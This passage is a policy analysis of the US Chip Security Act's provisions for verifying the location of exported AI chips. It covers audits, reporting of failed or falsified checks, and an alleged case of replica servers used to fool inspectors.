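The reference to the user's "approved destination" might have helped more. Company-1 allegedly kept replicas in a rented warehouse. If its approval had named a data centre, auditors would have had to look for the servers there instead of accepting boxes in a warehouse. This would have worked only if Commerce had checked the address before approving it, since prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had false leases for data-centre space.

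Commerce could also use the phrase "reliable verification" to reject weak inventories. After the Super Micro case, a seller's own count of labels would be hard to defend as reliable. The department would not need new authority from Congress to require auditors to power up a random sample of servers.

A location check would expose a dummy that couldn't reply, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the check to establish which chip replied. A spare in Malaysia could send back its true location while the chip it replaced was in Shanghai. To prevent this, Commerce's rule would need to tie each reply to a recorded chip identity.

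### Reporting failed and falsified checks

The May 2025 version of the bill would have required licence holders to report "credible information" that a chip was not at its approved location, had gone to another user or had been tampered with, including through attempts to spoof or mislead a security mechanism. The reporting duty has since become broader in some ways and narrower in others.

In March 2026, the wording changed so that an exporter would have to report a chip when a mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. This is stronger than the earlier wording when chips stop responding. If five GPUs stopped responding, the exporter might not have had to report them before, for lack of credible information about where they were, but now the failed check would be enough. The new wording is weaker when a chip moves between two permitted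 countries, because the exporter no longer has to report every wrong location.

The March version also added "falsify" to the forms of tampering. Relabelling replicas before an audit would probably count as an attempt to falsify or mislead the audit, even though nobody had touched the missing servers. But somebody would have to notice the substitution, and a successful one makes the check pass, so there is no failure to report.

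No one has decided who would have to report, either. Under the June text, Commerce would first ask the public which kinds of people the duty should cover. An owner who is hiding missing chips is unlikely to report the fraud, so the duty should also cover auditors, sellers and whoever runs the location servers.

Companies would get "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure. That is fair to an honest operator with a broken network card, but a dishonest one could use the time to find a spare chip. BIS could avoid this by requiring immediate notice of each failure and letting the company explain it later.

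### The optional record

Every version would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, but none would require it. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. The record would also make inventories more useful, because without it an auditor must rely on the seller's or owner's list to know how many chips a site should have.

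The June text would give Commerce more sources for the record than the original 2025 bill. The original would have let Commerce demand information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June text would also let it ask people involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically securing an exported chip. That would probably include resellers and data centres that host other companies' hardware.

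The bill doesn't specify which identifiers to record. An entry showing that a site has 1,000 H200s would do little to expose substituted spares, because any 1,000 H200s would match it. Commerce could ask for "essential information" about each chip's security mechanism, which might include its public key. It would also need records of scrapped chips, which the bill's record-keeping clause doesn't mention.

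### The dispute over feasibility

The day after the indictment became public, Cotton and Huizenga cited the dummy servers in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked Commerce to start requiring technical measures without waiting for the bill to pass, while conceding that "no tool is foolproof". They described the Act as requiring location verification. Six days later, the House committee approved a version that would let Commerce accept audits instead, although the dummy servers had allegedly fooled auditors.

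In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast defended the bill by arguing that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't reach China's military. Huizenga added that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents the choice of methods as an advantage because a computer deliberately kept offline can't respond to a location check. That is a good reason to allow audits for those computers, but not to accept audits alone from everyone.

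The chip industry has objected that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing could damage trust in American chips. In a letter, the CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate proposals before requiring them.

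The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the trade associations wanted proof that location checks worked at global scale before a mandate, but opposed the deployment that could provide it. The June text partly accommodates the industry by adding a study and public consultation before the rules.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account of private talks would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence requirement makes it easier to believe.

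The industry's objection is therefore fairly weak against basic location checks, and it hardly applies to on-site audits, which aren't new and don't take place on the chip. The objection is stronger against requiring checks that a determined owner can't fool. Nvidia may well be able to locate a chip whose owner isn't trying to deceive it, but that doesn't mean it can detect a decoy that relays responses from a real chip in the next hall.

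Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before a GPU could connect. A replica might still fool an inspector, but the missing GPU would be worth much less to a smuggler if it couldn't run without a licence. This law would probably be harder to pass, because Huizenga specifies that nothing in the June text directs Commerce to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality.

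### Predictable audits

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The word does allow regular, announced visits. With a fixed annual audit, an owner who sold chips the day after one would have almost a year before the next. If auditors instead had a one-in-twelve chance of visiting each month, they would still average one visit a year, but that owner would face about a 23% chance of another visit within three months.

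An unannounced inspection might have helped in December 2025, when two men allegedly relabelled replicas the day before the Commerce Department's visit. An officer who arrived a day earlier might have found labels that didn't match the list. But surprise would do little against an owner who had already prepared the substitutes.

Rehman also complains that the bill's pace is too slow. Basic mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2027, and stronger ones could take about four years after the bill becomes law. These are maximum times, so Commerce could move faster.

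The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips or circumventing the mechanisms on a large scale. Commerce should include the cost of replicas and spares in that estimate. Breaking into a GPU's firmware may take a skilled team months, but if inspectors check only labels, a smuggler can avoid that work by putting a new sticker on an empty case.
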